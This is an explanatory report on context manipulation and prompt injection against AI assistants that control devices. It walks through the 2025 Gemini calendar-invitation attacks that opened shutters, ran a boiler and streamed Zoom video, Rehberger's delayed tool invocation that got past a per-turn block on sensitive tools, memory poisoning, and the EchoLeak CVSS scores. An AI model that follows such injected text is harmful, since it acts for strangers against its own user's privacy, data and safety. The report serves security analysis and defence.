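# Assessing the risk of context manipulation in AI assistants that control devices

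## What context manipulation is and how it differs from memory corruption

Context manipulation is a class of attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). The model's context is all the input available to it when it produces its next output, including text and, in many systems, images and audio. An attacker who can change part of the context, for instance by sending an email that an assistant will later summarise, may be able to make the assistant act for the attacker instead of its user. The best-known form is prompt injection, in which the attacker adds instructions to the context.

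Manipulating the context of a chatbot that only answers questions usually produces a bad answer. Assistants now also open apps, read notifications, run commands on computers and switch household appliances, so manipulating their context can turn on a boiler. Security engineers have decades of experience with device takeovers by outsiders, but much of it concerns memory corruption, a software flaw that lets an attacker read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory. Context manipulation needs no such flaw, which accounts for most of the difficulty in assessing it.

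### From a request to an action

Suppose a user asks a home assistant what is on the calendar today and tells it to turn on the heating. The assistant's model only produces output and has no connection to the calendar or the thermostat. Ordinary software around the model turns some of that output into actions.

The software first assembles the context by joining the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, anything the assistant has saved to memory from earlier conversations, the conversation so far, and the user's new sentence into one sequence. A tool is a function the assistant can call to act outside the conversation. Here, one tool lists calendar events and another sets the thermostat.

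The model then plans, starting with a short structured line that names the calendar tool and gives today's date. The surrounding software recognises the line, runs the function under the user's account, adds the returned list of events, with their titles, times and places, to the context, and runs the model again. The second output names the thermostat tool and a temperature. The software sends the command, and the thermostat reports success, which is also added to the context. A third run produces the sentence the user hears, which says that the dentist appointment is at three and the heating is on. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes LLM agents in general as this kind of loop, in which software acts on the model's output and feeds the results back in as context.

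Large assistants add an orchestrator, a model that plans the task and calls specialised agents for calendar, mail or home devices. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes this hierarchy in Google's Gemini assistants. Each agent has its own tools and a private context, and only its output goes back to the orchestrator. This should limit the damage when one agent reads something hostile, but the calendar agent has to report event titles, so a hostile title still reaches the orchestrator.

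The operator or the user supplied nearly everything in the example, but the event title can come from anyone whose invitation reaches the calendar, and Google Calendar has a setting that displays invitations from everyone. Emails, shared documents, web pages and notifications bring in strangers' text the same way. If one of today's event titles contains a request to the assistant about the thermostat, the second run of the model starts with two requests about the heating in its context, one from the user and one from a stranger. The tool call consists of a tool name and a temperature whichever request the output follows, so the thermostat's software cannot determine which one produced it.

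### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's context to make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer who types instructions into a shop's chatbot to get a discount is attacking the shop, whose own instructions are in the same context. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are inside content that the assistant reads for its user, as with the calendar title. The attacker is a third party and, as NIST points out, the user is often the victim.

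Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They observed that when an application retrieves outside material and passes it to the model, processing that material comes close to running a stranger's code. The delivery routes they listed include leaving text on a web page for a search to find, sending it by email, and persuading users to paste it in themselves.

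Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, defines it as getting a model to ignore or override its safety behaviour so that it produces output it should withhold. Jailbreaking is therefore about the content of a request, whereas prompt injection is about who made it. Willison (2024), the developer who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, complained that people kept using his term when they meant jailbreaking. He also faulted an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for classifying one under the other. The 2025 edition places jailbreaks under "direct prompting attack", a broader heading for everything a hostile user types.

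The distinction matters in practice for assistants that control devices. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) treat injection as the step that gets text into the context and jailbreaking as a possible second step that gets past the model's refusals. They add that injection may be enough by itself when the injected text asks for something the model would ordinarily do. Turning on the heating is one example. Training models to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection here, because a request to heat a room is dangerous only if the wrong person makes it.

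Context manipulation is broader than either form of injection. If an attacker altered a sensor reading so that the assistant's context showed an indoor temperature of five degrees, a helpful assistant might well turn up the heating. A filter that looks for commands would miss this attack because the false reading contains no instruction.

### Poisoning the conversation and poisoning saved memory

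How long the attacker's text can influence the assistant depends on where it ends up. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* divides the technique by whether the text enters the current thread or the assistant's saved memory.

Text that enters a conversation normally stays in the context for later turns, so an injected instruction can leave one answer harmless and still influence the next. MITRE's *Thread* notes that such instructions can persist for longer as context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grow larger, and that one poisoned message may affect everyone who shares a thread. Starting a new conversation removes the problem, provided nothing has been carried over.

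Many assistants have a saved memory, a database of facts and preferences about the user that they put back into the context of later conversations. According to MITRE's *Memory*, this store is vulnerable because users control it through ordinary conversation, by asking the assistant to remember something, and injected text can contain the same request. Nassi and colleagues describe a two-stage attack in which the attacker first poisons the current conversation, and the poisoned conversation then writes to saved memory. The planted entry will still be there next week even if the user deletes the original email or invitation.

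Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports that companies have already tried this on the public for commercial reasons, by hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking the button opens an assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. This case does not fit neatly into either of the two kinds of injection. The text arrives in the user's message, as in a direct attack, but someone else wrote it to deceive the user. A defence that trusted everything in the user's message and distrusted everything from outside would let it through.

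### What a buffer overflow does

Memory corruption works at a much lower level. A buffer is a stretch of computer memory that a program sets aside for data. Suppose a small program on the thermostat keeps a room's name in a 16-byte buffer, and the programmer forgot to check the length of names arriving over the network. On a typical 64-bit machine, the next 8 bytes might hold housekeeping data, and the 8 bytes after that might hold the return address, which is where the processor continues in the program after the routine that copies the name has finished.

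The name "Living room" takes 11 bytes and fits in the 16-byte buffer. If an attacker sends 32 bytes, the first 16 fill the buffer, the next 8 overwrite the housekeeping data, and the last 8 replace the return address. When the routine ends, the processor jumps to the address the attacker supplied. The attacker may have put new machine instructions there, or may have chosen the address of a useful function already in the program. Either way, the device runs code that its programmer never meant to run at that point.

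The flaw can be traced to one copying operation that lacks a length check, and adding the check removes it. Other defences make a remaining flaw harder to exploit. A compiler can place a known value between the buffer and the return address and have the program stop if that value changes, and a processor can block the execution of code in memory regions meant for data. In February 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI jointly issued a *Secure by Design Alert*, part of a series that aims to eliminate entire classes of vulnerability during product design.

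In the calendar example, by contrast, every component works as specified. No code has changed, and an engineer reviewing the calendar and thermostat programs would find nothing to correct. The title fits its field, and the calendar stores and returns it correctly. The model continues from the context it has, as designed. The tool call is well formed, the user's account has permission to set the thermostat, and the thermostat carries out a valid command from that account.

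The absence of altered code doesn't fully distinguish the two attacks, since an overflow that jumps to an existing function adds no code either. But the overflow makes the program break its own rules by writing past the end of a buffer. The injected request breaks none of the program's rules, and the failure is that the system carries out the attacker's wishes instead of the user's. An overflow usually requires knowledge of how a particular program lays out its memory, while an injection requires a sentence in ordinary language. However, Brodt and colleagues class the outcome of prompt injection as non-deterministic, meaning the same sentence may work on one occasion and fail on the next. An assistant can have both problems, but Brodt and colleagues exclude buffer overflows in LLM applications from "promptware", their word for prompts engineered to behave like malware, because no prompt triggers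 such an attack and the model plays no part in it.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input, such as a surname, into the middle of a command. If the visitor types SQL punctuation and another command instead of a surname, the database engine runs that command too. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the engine parses the command before inserting the surname as a plain value, so nothing the visitor types can change the command's structure.

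Prompt injection resembles SQL injection. NIST traces many weaknesses of LLM applications to data and instructions reaching the model through one channel, and likens this to the flaw behind SQL injection. But in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C worries that engineers who remember how SQL injection came under control will expect prompt injection to come under control too.

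The successful remedies only had to enforce a distinction between instructions and data that already existed. A database engine executes instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. The same goes for buffer overflows. David C gives the example of Memory Tagging Extension, a feature of ARM processors that labels regions of memory and enforces the separation between them. An LLM has no such distinction to enforce. It receives a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. If a recruiter's system prompts a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it, both the recruiter's request and the candidate's instruction are earlier text that makes some continuations more probable than others.

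Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark outside text as data, or run a detector over that text. David C argues that all of these methods impose a distinction between "instruction" and "data" on a technology that has no such distinction itself. It is therefore "very possible", in David C's view, that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

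Chat systems mark the source of text with role labels for the system prompt, the user, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools, and developers train models to respect them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internal activity of several models to see whether the labels work. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening and found that its output depended on the style of the text, while the labels made almost no difference. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct labels, 83% with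 all labels removed, and 85% when every passage was labelled as user input.

The gardening conversation is one case on one fairly small model, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in other models. They also connect it to behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

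This supports the NCSC post but also corrects it slightly. "Next token" describes what a model is trained to produce, and does not by itself rule out that training could teach a model to put labels above everything else. The models in this study do carry an internal signal for who is speaking, but an outsider can set that signal by imitating a style, so it cannot serve as a security boundary. Models can also resist attacks that resemble ones they have encountered before. In one of the study's tests, plain injected commands succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. Ye and colleagues attribute such results largely to memorising familiar patterns, and cite work in which human testers reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. It is still unclear whether some future design could keep the two kinds of text apart.

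### The confusable deputy and the risk that remains

David C proposes treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem rather than as a form of code injection. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate permissions because someone who lacks them has tricked it. In the textbook case, a shared compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler uses its own permission to overwrite it.

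An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed because the program can find out who is making a request. The compiler can check whether the user may write to a file, or it can run with the user's permissions instead of its own. The assistant in the heating example would need to establish, before each action, whether the user or the author of a calendar title is behind it. A model cannot reliably recover that information from its context, and developers cannot patch this flaw, which is why the NCSC post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy." For design purposes, the post equates the worst outcome of an injection with whatever an attacker could do if given the assistant's tools directly.

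If the flaw stays, deciding how much of it a given product can tolerate requires three terms from risk assessment. Impact is the harm a successful attack would do. Likelihood is how probable such an attack is, which assessors often estimate from how little skill, access and time it takes. Residual risk is the combination of impact and likelihood that remains once defences are in place. David C expects prompt injection to persist as a residual risk that no product can remove, and concludes that an LLM may be the wrong basis for a system whose security cannot tolerate that risk.

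## How a calendar invitation controlled a home through Gemini

In August 2025, Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of the security firm SafeBreach published a set of attacks on Gemini, Google's assistant, that includes a real version of the heating example. The attacks started from text in a calendar invitation, an email or a shared file. The researchers used them to switch off the lights, turn on a boiler and raise the shutters in a Tel Aviv flat, according to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025). They believe this was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences.

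### The accounts, the assistants and the attacker

Nassi and colleagues attacked three products already in public use: the Gemini web application, the Gemini mobile application, and Google Assistant, a Gemini-powered voice assistant with operating-system permissions on Android phones. They used only their own accounts and appliances. They reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google changed the assistants before the study came out, so the results apply to Gemini as it was in early 2025.

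The study assumes an attacker who knows the victim's email address and can send it an invitation, an email or a shared file. The attacker has a laptop but no training in machine learning and no inside knowledge of Gemini. Cohen told Wired that the team wrote all its hostile text in plain English. To attack another person, the attacker only has to send another invitation. The study's list of likely attackers includes a burglar, a marketer, an obsessive fan, and a boss or spouse who wants to know where the victim is. Several of these people already know the victim, which makes it easier to get an invitation onto the calendar.

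The victim also has to ask Gemini about upcoming events or recent emails. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because people already check their calendars and inboxes several times a day. The label slightly understates the user's part in the home-control cases, where the user must ask a question and then give a suitable reply.

### From a calendar title to an open window

The attacks use three of the agents under Gemini's orchestrator. One handles Google Calendar, one controls appliances such as lights, thermostats and locks through Google Home, and one, called Utilities, operates the phone. Google designed the system to keep each agent's context private and to let only the orchestrator launch agents, so the calendar agent can't call the home agent if it reads something hostile.

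The window attack starts with an invitation whose title has several parts. One part imitates the markers that end a list of events and begin new instructions, so that the remaining text seems to come from outside the calendar. Another gives the assistant a role connected with Google Home and specifies the action, partly in the format of a tool call. The last part makes the action depend on a later message containing one of a few everyday words of thanks or agreement.

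The rest takes two turns of conversation:

1. The user asks Gemini about upcoming meetings. The orchestrator launches the calendar agent, which fetches the events and returns them with their titles. The hostile title is now in the orchestrator's context, but the window stays shut.
2. The user thanks Gemini. This message contains no request, but the orchestrator's context now holds an instruction tied to just such a message. The orchestrator launches the home agent, which sends the command to open the window.

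The attack did not break Google's rule. The calendar agent only returned an event title, as designed, and the orchestrator called the home agent. The rule restricts which component can launch an agent, but not whose instructions the orchestrator follows.

Nassi and colleagues did not test which parts of the title were necessary. The imitation markers fit Ye and colleagues' later finding that models judge the source of text largely by its style, but a plainer title might have worked as well. It is also unclear whether the windows themselves opened or only their shutters. Nassi and colleagues refer to opening the windows and warn that a burglar could climb in, whereas Wired describes smart shutters rolling up over four windows. Raised shutters would let someone look into the flat, but a burglar would still have to get past the glass.

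### Why the attack waits for a reply

An instruction to open the window immediately would have run into another of Google's defences. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, came across that defence in November 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard. He published a way round it in February 2024 in *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

Rehberger had found that injected text could make the assistant call several tools at once, including those for flights and hotels, but not the Workspace tool, which reads the user's emails and documents. He concluded that Google blocked sensitive tools in any turn when untrusted content entered the context. He therefore wrote an email that described what the assistant should do at the user's next request. Gemini summarised the email normally. When he then asked something else, it searched his files for a document about cats and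 copied the text into the chat.

This technique is called delayed tool invocation. It works because the block applies to only one turn, while the attacker's text remains in the context for later ones. By the second turn, the newest message comes from the user, and the planted instruction makes the tool call look like something the user wants.

In 2024 Rehberger considered the harm limited because the document appeared only in the victim's own chat and Google had already closed the route he knew of for sending such text to an attacker. But he warned that the impact would be high if Google added a tool with "write" capabilities, which could change things as well as read them. The home agent in the 2025 attacks is such a tool, and the attacker doesn't need to get any data back from it.

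### The five threat classes

Nassi and colleagues sort their 14 scenarios into five classes, but every attack begins with short-term context poisoning, in which hostile text enters the current conversation. Sometimes this step alone is enough to do harm. In one demonstration, a meeting title made Gemini respond to the user's thanks by recommending an investment in a Kickstarter project, with a link. The attack needed no tool call because the harm was the unwanted advertisement itself.

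Despite the label "short-term," the threat can outlast the conversation because the invitation remains in the calendar. A question about the week of the event can bring the hostile text back even in a new conversation. In a later analysis of the Zoom attack, Brodt and colleagues noted that the text can take effect whenever the user asks about calendar events, though they added that this is not guaranteed.

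Long-term memory poisoning writes to Saved Info, Gemini's saved memory. For this class, the study relies on an attack Rehberger described in February 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden text made Gemini end the summary with a conditional instruction and an offer to tell him more. When he answered yes, Gemini saved several false facts about him, including that he was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Gemini shows a notice when it saves something, so an attentive user could catch the false entry.

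In tool misuse, the agent that reads the hostile text also carries out the attack. For example, a meeting title made the calendar agent delete another event, chosen at random, from the victim's calendar. Nearly any English word in the user's next message triggered the deletion, so the user did not have to say anything polite to set it off.

In automatic agent invocation, the attacker's text arrives through the calendar agent and the home agent carries out the harmful action, as in the window case. Another invitation title caused the home agent to turn on the boiler in the same way. Nassi and colleagues regard this as a form of tool misuse, but they classify it separately because it lets the attacker use permissions that the calendar agent does not have. A company that reviewed only its calendar agent would conclude that the agent could at worst disrupt someone's schedule.

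### From the assistant into other apps

The fifth class, automatic app invocation, moves the attack outside Gemini through the Utilities agent. According to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*, this agent can open websites, apps and settings on the phone. It works with Gemini automatically on Android, but users can disconnect it.

Opening an app can be risky because Android gives permissions to each app separately, and someone who uses Zoom for meetings has normally allowed it to use the camera and microphone. Google lists taking a selfie as something Utilities can do, but not streaming live video to another person. However, Gemini has a tool that opens links, and a link to a Zoom meeting opens Zoom. In the demonstration, the invitation's title contained a link to a meeting run by the attacker. After the user asked about upcoming events and then thanked Gemini,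 the phone opened Zoom and began streaming video of the user into the attacker's meeting.

Zoom received a valid meeting link and used permissions that the user had granted for other calls, so the attack required no flaw in Zoom. The attacker exploited two confused deputies in sequence, using Gemini's permission to open apps and then Zoom's permission to use the camera. Removing Gemini's camera access would not have stopped the video, because only Zoom used the camera.

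An attacker can also use the phone's web browser, which can contact any server on the internet. One invitation title made Gemini open a page on the researchers' server. The request revealed the phone's IP address, which the researchers could use to estimate its location. The page also started downloading a file to the phone.

An attacker can also use the browser to steal data. Nassi and colleagues sent two invitations. One made Gemini add a link to its answers about the calendar, with the names of the user's events in the address. The other made Gemini open that link when the user said thanks. The browser then requested the address, and the attacker's server recorded it, including the titles of six meetings.

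Nassi, Cohen and Yair repeated the method with email, using a hostile subject line instead of an invitation. In the study they call this the exfiltration of a user's emails, but the request contained only the subject of one message. On their project page they describe it more accurately as the theft of email subjects. A subject line can be sensitive, but the study does not demonstrate getting whole messages out through a web address, which would be a bigger achievement.

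The researchers call the step from Gemini into other apps "on-device lateral movement". In network security, lateral movement is when an intruder moves from one compromised machine to the next. On the phone, the attacker moves between apps without compromising the second one. A risk assessment that lists only Gemini's own tools therefore understates what an attacker can reach. The assessor also has to consider what each installed app will do when it receives a link.

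### Conditions and gaps in the evidence

The attack cannot work until the invitation is on the victim's calendar. According to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*, users can have invitations added automatically from everyone, automatically from known senders only, or only after they respond to the invitation email. Known senders are people in the user's contacts or organisation and anyone the user has interacted with before.

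Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management for Google Workspace, argued to Wired that the researchers had changed the default setting. The researchers replied that they had also run some of the attacks through email subjects and document titles. The paper includes the subject lines used to launch Zoom and to leak an email's subject, which supports their claim about email. It is less clear about documents, because its summary table lists a Google document as the route for the spam and offensive-speech attacks, while the text describes calendar invitations for both.

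The default seems to have become stricter since then. In December 2025, *How to Prevent Spam Events on Your Google Calendar*, a Brown University help page (Oliveira, 2025), still gave "From everyone" as Google's default. By September 2026, according to Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, the default was to add events automatically only from people the user had interacted with before. This keeps strangers' invitations off the calendar until the user accepts them, but it does not block invitations from a colleague or a former partner, or hostile email subjects.

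The app-launching attacks work only on Android, because they require an operating system that lets the assistant open other apps. Through the web version, an attacker can still plant text in the conversation or delete calendar events, but cannot start Zoom on the victim's phone.

Nassi and colleagues count 14 demonstrated attacks, but their text describes running only 11. The saved-memory attack, which they list as disinformation, is Rehberger's. They infer the phishing attack from the Kickstarter case, reasoning that if Gemini will recommend one link, it could recommend a page that steals passwords. The technical step is small, but the argument doesn't establish how many users would type a password into that page.

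The worm, a program that spreads itself from victim to victim, is a bigger extrapolation. It would have to extract the addresses of the victim's contacts, send them to the attacker's server, and email each contact the same hostile text. The researchers had shown only a single email subject leaving the phone. In the abstract of their talk at the DEF CON security conference, Nassi and colleagues count 15 attacks and include the worm among the demonstrations, but in the paper they say only that attackers could build one. They also predict, again without testing it, that attackers will plant hostile text in public places, such as a restaurant's name on Google Maps, where it would affect anyone whose assistant looked up places to eat nearby.

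The most important information missing from the study is the attacks' success rate over repeated trials. Videos of the researchers' demonstrations show that the attacks could succeed against Google's live products, although Google's statement in the paper calls the scenarios "theoretical" and Wen told Wired that no malicious hackers had exploited the vulnerabilities. Because injections do not work every time, viewers cannot tell from a video whether an attack succeeds nine times in ten or once in fifty. The success rate matters less to an attacker who can send invitations to thousands of people than to a burglar who needs one particular window to open tonight.

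## How the Gemini study scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues had no success rates for their attacks, so they rated each one by the harm it would do and by how little an attacker would need to carry it out. Their method is a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. It has four steps: identify the assets and the adversary, analyse the threats, rate the risk of each one, and rate it again assuming defences are in place. The third step produced the study's headline figure, that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. The fourth led to the claim that defences could reduce every threat to medium risk or below.

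### Assets and impact

The study's TARA covers the assets of a private individual who uses Gemini to read email, schedule meetings and control appliances, whereas organisations normally use a TARA to protect their own assets. The assets are the user's personal data, the apps the assistant can open, the user's devices and appliances, and the user's "mode and mood", which is the study's term for present location, live image and voice, and mental state. Because mental state is on the list, an insulting answer counts as a threat. An employer's data and reputation are not on the list, so a company whose staff use Gemini would have to redo the ratings. The adversary is an ordinary person who knows the user's email address.

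The researchers rate the harm from each threat on four scales. Each scale has five levels, and the lowest is negligible, which means no effect.

| | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Loss under $100 | Under $1,000 | Under $10,000 | Over $10,000 |
| Operational | Easy to reverse | Some effort to reverse | Significant effort to reverse | Lost capability, such as a stolen account |
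| Safety | Slight effect on mental health | Significant effect on mental health, or a negligible physical effect | Physical effect that could lead to further harm | Threat to life |
| Privacy | Theft of non-sensitive data | Discovery of the user's location | Theft of important data, such as calendar events | Theft of sensitive data, such as emails, or live recording |

The impact score is the highest of four ratings, which cover financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. For the attack that opened a window, the researchers rate the financial harm as negligible and the operational harm as minor, since the user can close the window. They rate the safety harm as severe because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy harm as critical because someone could photograph the user at home. The impact is therefore critical. Without the privacy rating, it would be severe, and the risk would be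 one level lower.

Unlike the safety rating, the privacy rating would still apply if only the shutters opened. But the privacy harm requires a person with a camera outside the flat, whereas the Zoom attack, which has the same privacy rating, delivers the video directly.

### Likelihood and the risk matrix

Likelihood is the mean of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, and higher scores mean easier attacks. The last two columns give the scores for the window attack, first against Gemini as the researchers found it and then with their proposed defences in place.

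| Factor | Meaning of 3 | Meaning of 0 | Window attack | With defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | Restricted tools, such as commercial spyware | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | Layman | A group of data scientists | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | Public information only | How the assistant is built | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | Under a day | Up to a year | 3 | 0 |
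| User interaction | None | Extensive, such as supplying personal details | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 15 | 7 |
| Mean | | | 2.5 | 1.17 |

The window attack loses a point on expertise because the researchers assume an attacker with a computing degree. It loses another on knowledge because the attacker needs the victim's email address, and a third because the victim has to take a common action, such as asking about upcoming meetings. The mean of the six scores is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, which counts as very likely because it is at least 2.4. A mean from 1.8 counts as likely, from 1.2 as moderately likely, from 0.6 as unlikely, and below 0.6 as very unlikely.

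The researchers then look up the risk in a matrix:

| | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

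The window attack is very likely and its impact is critical, so the risk is critical. Every other attack gets the same likelihood score except phishing, which scores 0 for user interaction because the victim must type in a password or card number. That lowers phishing's mean likelihood score to 2.17, which counts as likely.

Because each factor is scored in whole numbers, 15 is the lowest total that counts as very likely. A total of 14 would give a mean of 2.33 and lower the window attack's risk to very high. An assessor could justify removing a point because the user must also answer Gemini with a word of thanks or agreement, but could equally justify adding one because the team wrote its hostile text in plain English that a layperson could copy.

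The label "very likely" can mislead because it describes how easy an attack would be to attempt, and none of the six factors covers how often the model follows the injected text. An injection that worked once in fifty attempts would score 2.5, the same as one that never failed. Averaging the factors also lets easy ones offset a hard one, so an attack that needed inside knowledge of how Google built Gemini but scored 3 on everything else would also get 2.5.

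### The 73% figure

In their text, Nassi and colleagues rate four threats as critical: live video, the open window, stolen emails and the worm. They rate two as very high (stolen calendar events and phishing) and four as high (offensive speech, the boiler, the lights and finding the user's location). That puts 10 of 14 threats, or 71%, at high or above. The published 73% fits their summary table, which lists video streaming twice, once for the calendar route and once for email, giving 11 of 15. By coincidence, 8 of the 11 attacks the researchers ran are also rated high or above, which is 73% too.

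Two entries in the table break the study's own rules. The attack that downloads a file to the phone has a moderate safety rating but a minor overall impact, although the overall score should be the highest of the four. If the safety rating is right, the risk should be high, and the count rises to 11 of 14, or 79%. But the safety rating may be the mistake, because it is hard to see how a downloaded file affects the user's surroundings or mental health. Disinformation has a minor safety impact in the text but is rated negligible throughout in the table. The safety scale uses disinformation as its example of a minor effect, so the text is probably right and the risk should be medium instead of low. That correction does not change the headline figure.

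The ratings for the lights and the boiler matter more. The safety scale counts a negligible effect on the physical environment as moderate, so switching on a lamp is a high risk, the same as finding out where the user is. If the lights and boiler threats were both rated as minor in impact, the share of high or critical threats would fall to 8 of 14, or 57%. The study rates stolen emails as critical, though the one subject line that left the phone is closer to the calendar titles it rates as severe.

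Because the researchers rated every threat likely or very likely, any threat with at least a moderate impact scores high or above on the risk matrix. The headline figure is therefore the share of listed scenarios that they consider at least moderately harmful, and adding another minor scenario, such as a prank, would change it. The figure does not measure how probable an attack on a user is.

### The residual score

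For the final step, the researchers propose five defences that act before an attack does harm:

- Context isolation lets only an agent's output reach the orchestrator.
- Chaining prevention allows only the orchestrator to launch agents, and requires the user's confirmation when one agent calls a second tool in the same step.
- Input and output validation applies fixed rules to catch offensive words and the @ sign that calls an agent by name.
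- Control-flow integrity, named after a defence against memory corruption that restricts where a program may jump, requires confirmation for operations that involve outside data, or stops the assistant from launching agents after it has read such data.
- A/B testing runs a session with and without the outside content and asks the user to confirm if the results differ.

The Gemini study excludes a countdown with a cancel button from the defences it counts, on the grounds that it puts the burden on the user. But three of the defences it does count can also end by asking the user to confirm.

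According to the study, to get past the combined defences an attacker would need an AI specialist, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of those defences and several months of preparation. The likelihood becomes (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17, or unlikely. The impact of an open window is still critical, so the risk is medium on the matrix.

One more point would change this result. A total of 7 is the highest that counts as unlikely. A total of 8 gives a mean of 1.33, which counts as moderately likely and makes the window attack a high risk. The same extra point would move video streaming, stolen emails, stolen calendar events, phishing and the worm from medium to high. An attack would gain that point if it needed only a single powerful server instead of a cluster, or three weeks of preparation instead of several months. The researchers keep user interaction at 2, although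 a confirmation prompt would require the user to approve the attack. Scoring it 1 instead would lower the mean to 1.0.

The original total is therefore the lowest that counts as very likely, and the residual total is the highest that counts as unlikely. This makes the defences look as effective as the bands allow. If the original total were one point lower and the residual total one point higher, the risk of the window attack would fall from very high to high, instead of from critical to medium as in the study.

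There are also reasons to doubt the inputs. The window attack worked even though Gemini already had context isolation and the rule that only the orchestrator launches agents. The researchers give all five threat classes the same residual scores, but they list only chaining prevention against tool misuse. They describe that defence as covering several tools called in one step. In their demonstration, Gemini listed the calendar events in one turn and deleted one in the next, so the rule might never have applied. The validation rule has a similar gap, since the invitation that opened Zoom contained no @ sign.

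A smaller error is that the user interaction score for phishing rises from 0 to 2 once the defences are in place, as if they made the victim's part easier. Correcting this gives a mean of 0.83, which still rates as unlikely. More importantly, the residual scores are the researchers' estimates of what an attacker would need, and the researchers report no attempt to break the combined defences. A later attack on Gemini through phone notifications tested that kind of estimate in practice.

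### EchoLeak and the limits of CVSS

Most software companies rate a newly found flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rather than a TARA. They give the flaw a severity score from 0 to 10 and publish it under a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public register. One example involving context manipulation is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email and documents.

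Microsoft's advisory of 11 June 2025, reproduced on exploitDog's vulnerability-tracking page *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes an "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, so customers did not need to act, and it published the notice for transparency. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the security firm Aim Security described the flaw as a way to extract data from the user's connected Microsoft services without a click. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it.

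Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, which is critical. The full record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists the ratings behind that score. An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network without an account or any action by the user, and the attack complexity is low. The loss of confidentiality is high, the loss of integrity (unauthorised changes) is low, and availability is unaffected. Microsoft also recorded a changed scope, meaning that the attack harms something beyond the vulnerable component.

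NIST also scores published flaws, and it gave EchoLeak 7.5. CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) dates that assessment to 10 July. NIST agreed with Microsoft on how easy the attack was but recorded an unchanged scope and no loss of integrity. Under the CVSS formula, changing the scope alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding the low integrity loss raises it to 9.3. Scope is difficult to judge for an assistant because assessors have to decide whether the mailbox Copilot reads is part of Copilot or a separate system that Copilot has permission to use.

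Microsoft has scored other Copilot flaws both ways. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a later flaw scored 9.3, with the same ratings Microsoft gave EchoLeak, while STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists another scored 7.5, with the ratings NIST gave EchoLeak. The public descriptions are too brief to show whether the flaws differed that much. Disagreement over CVSS is also not limited to AI. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025), Microsoft and NIST agree on 263 of 320 individual ratings (82%) across 40 flaws.

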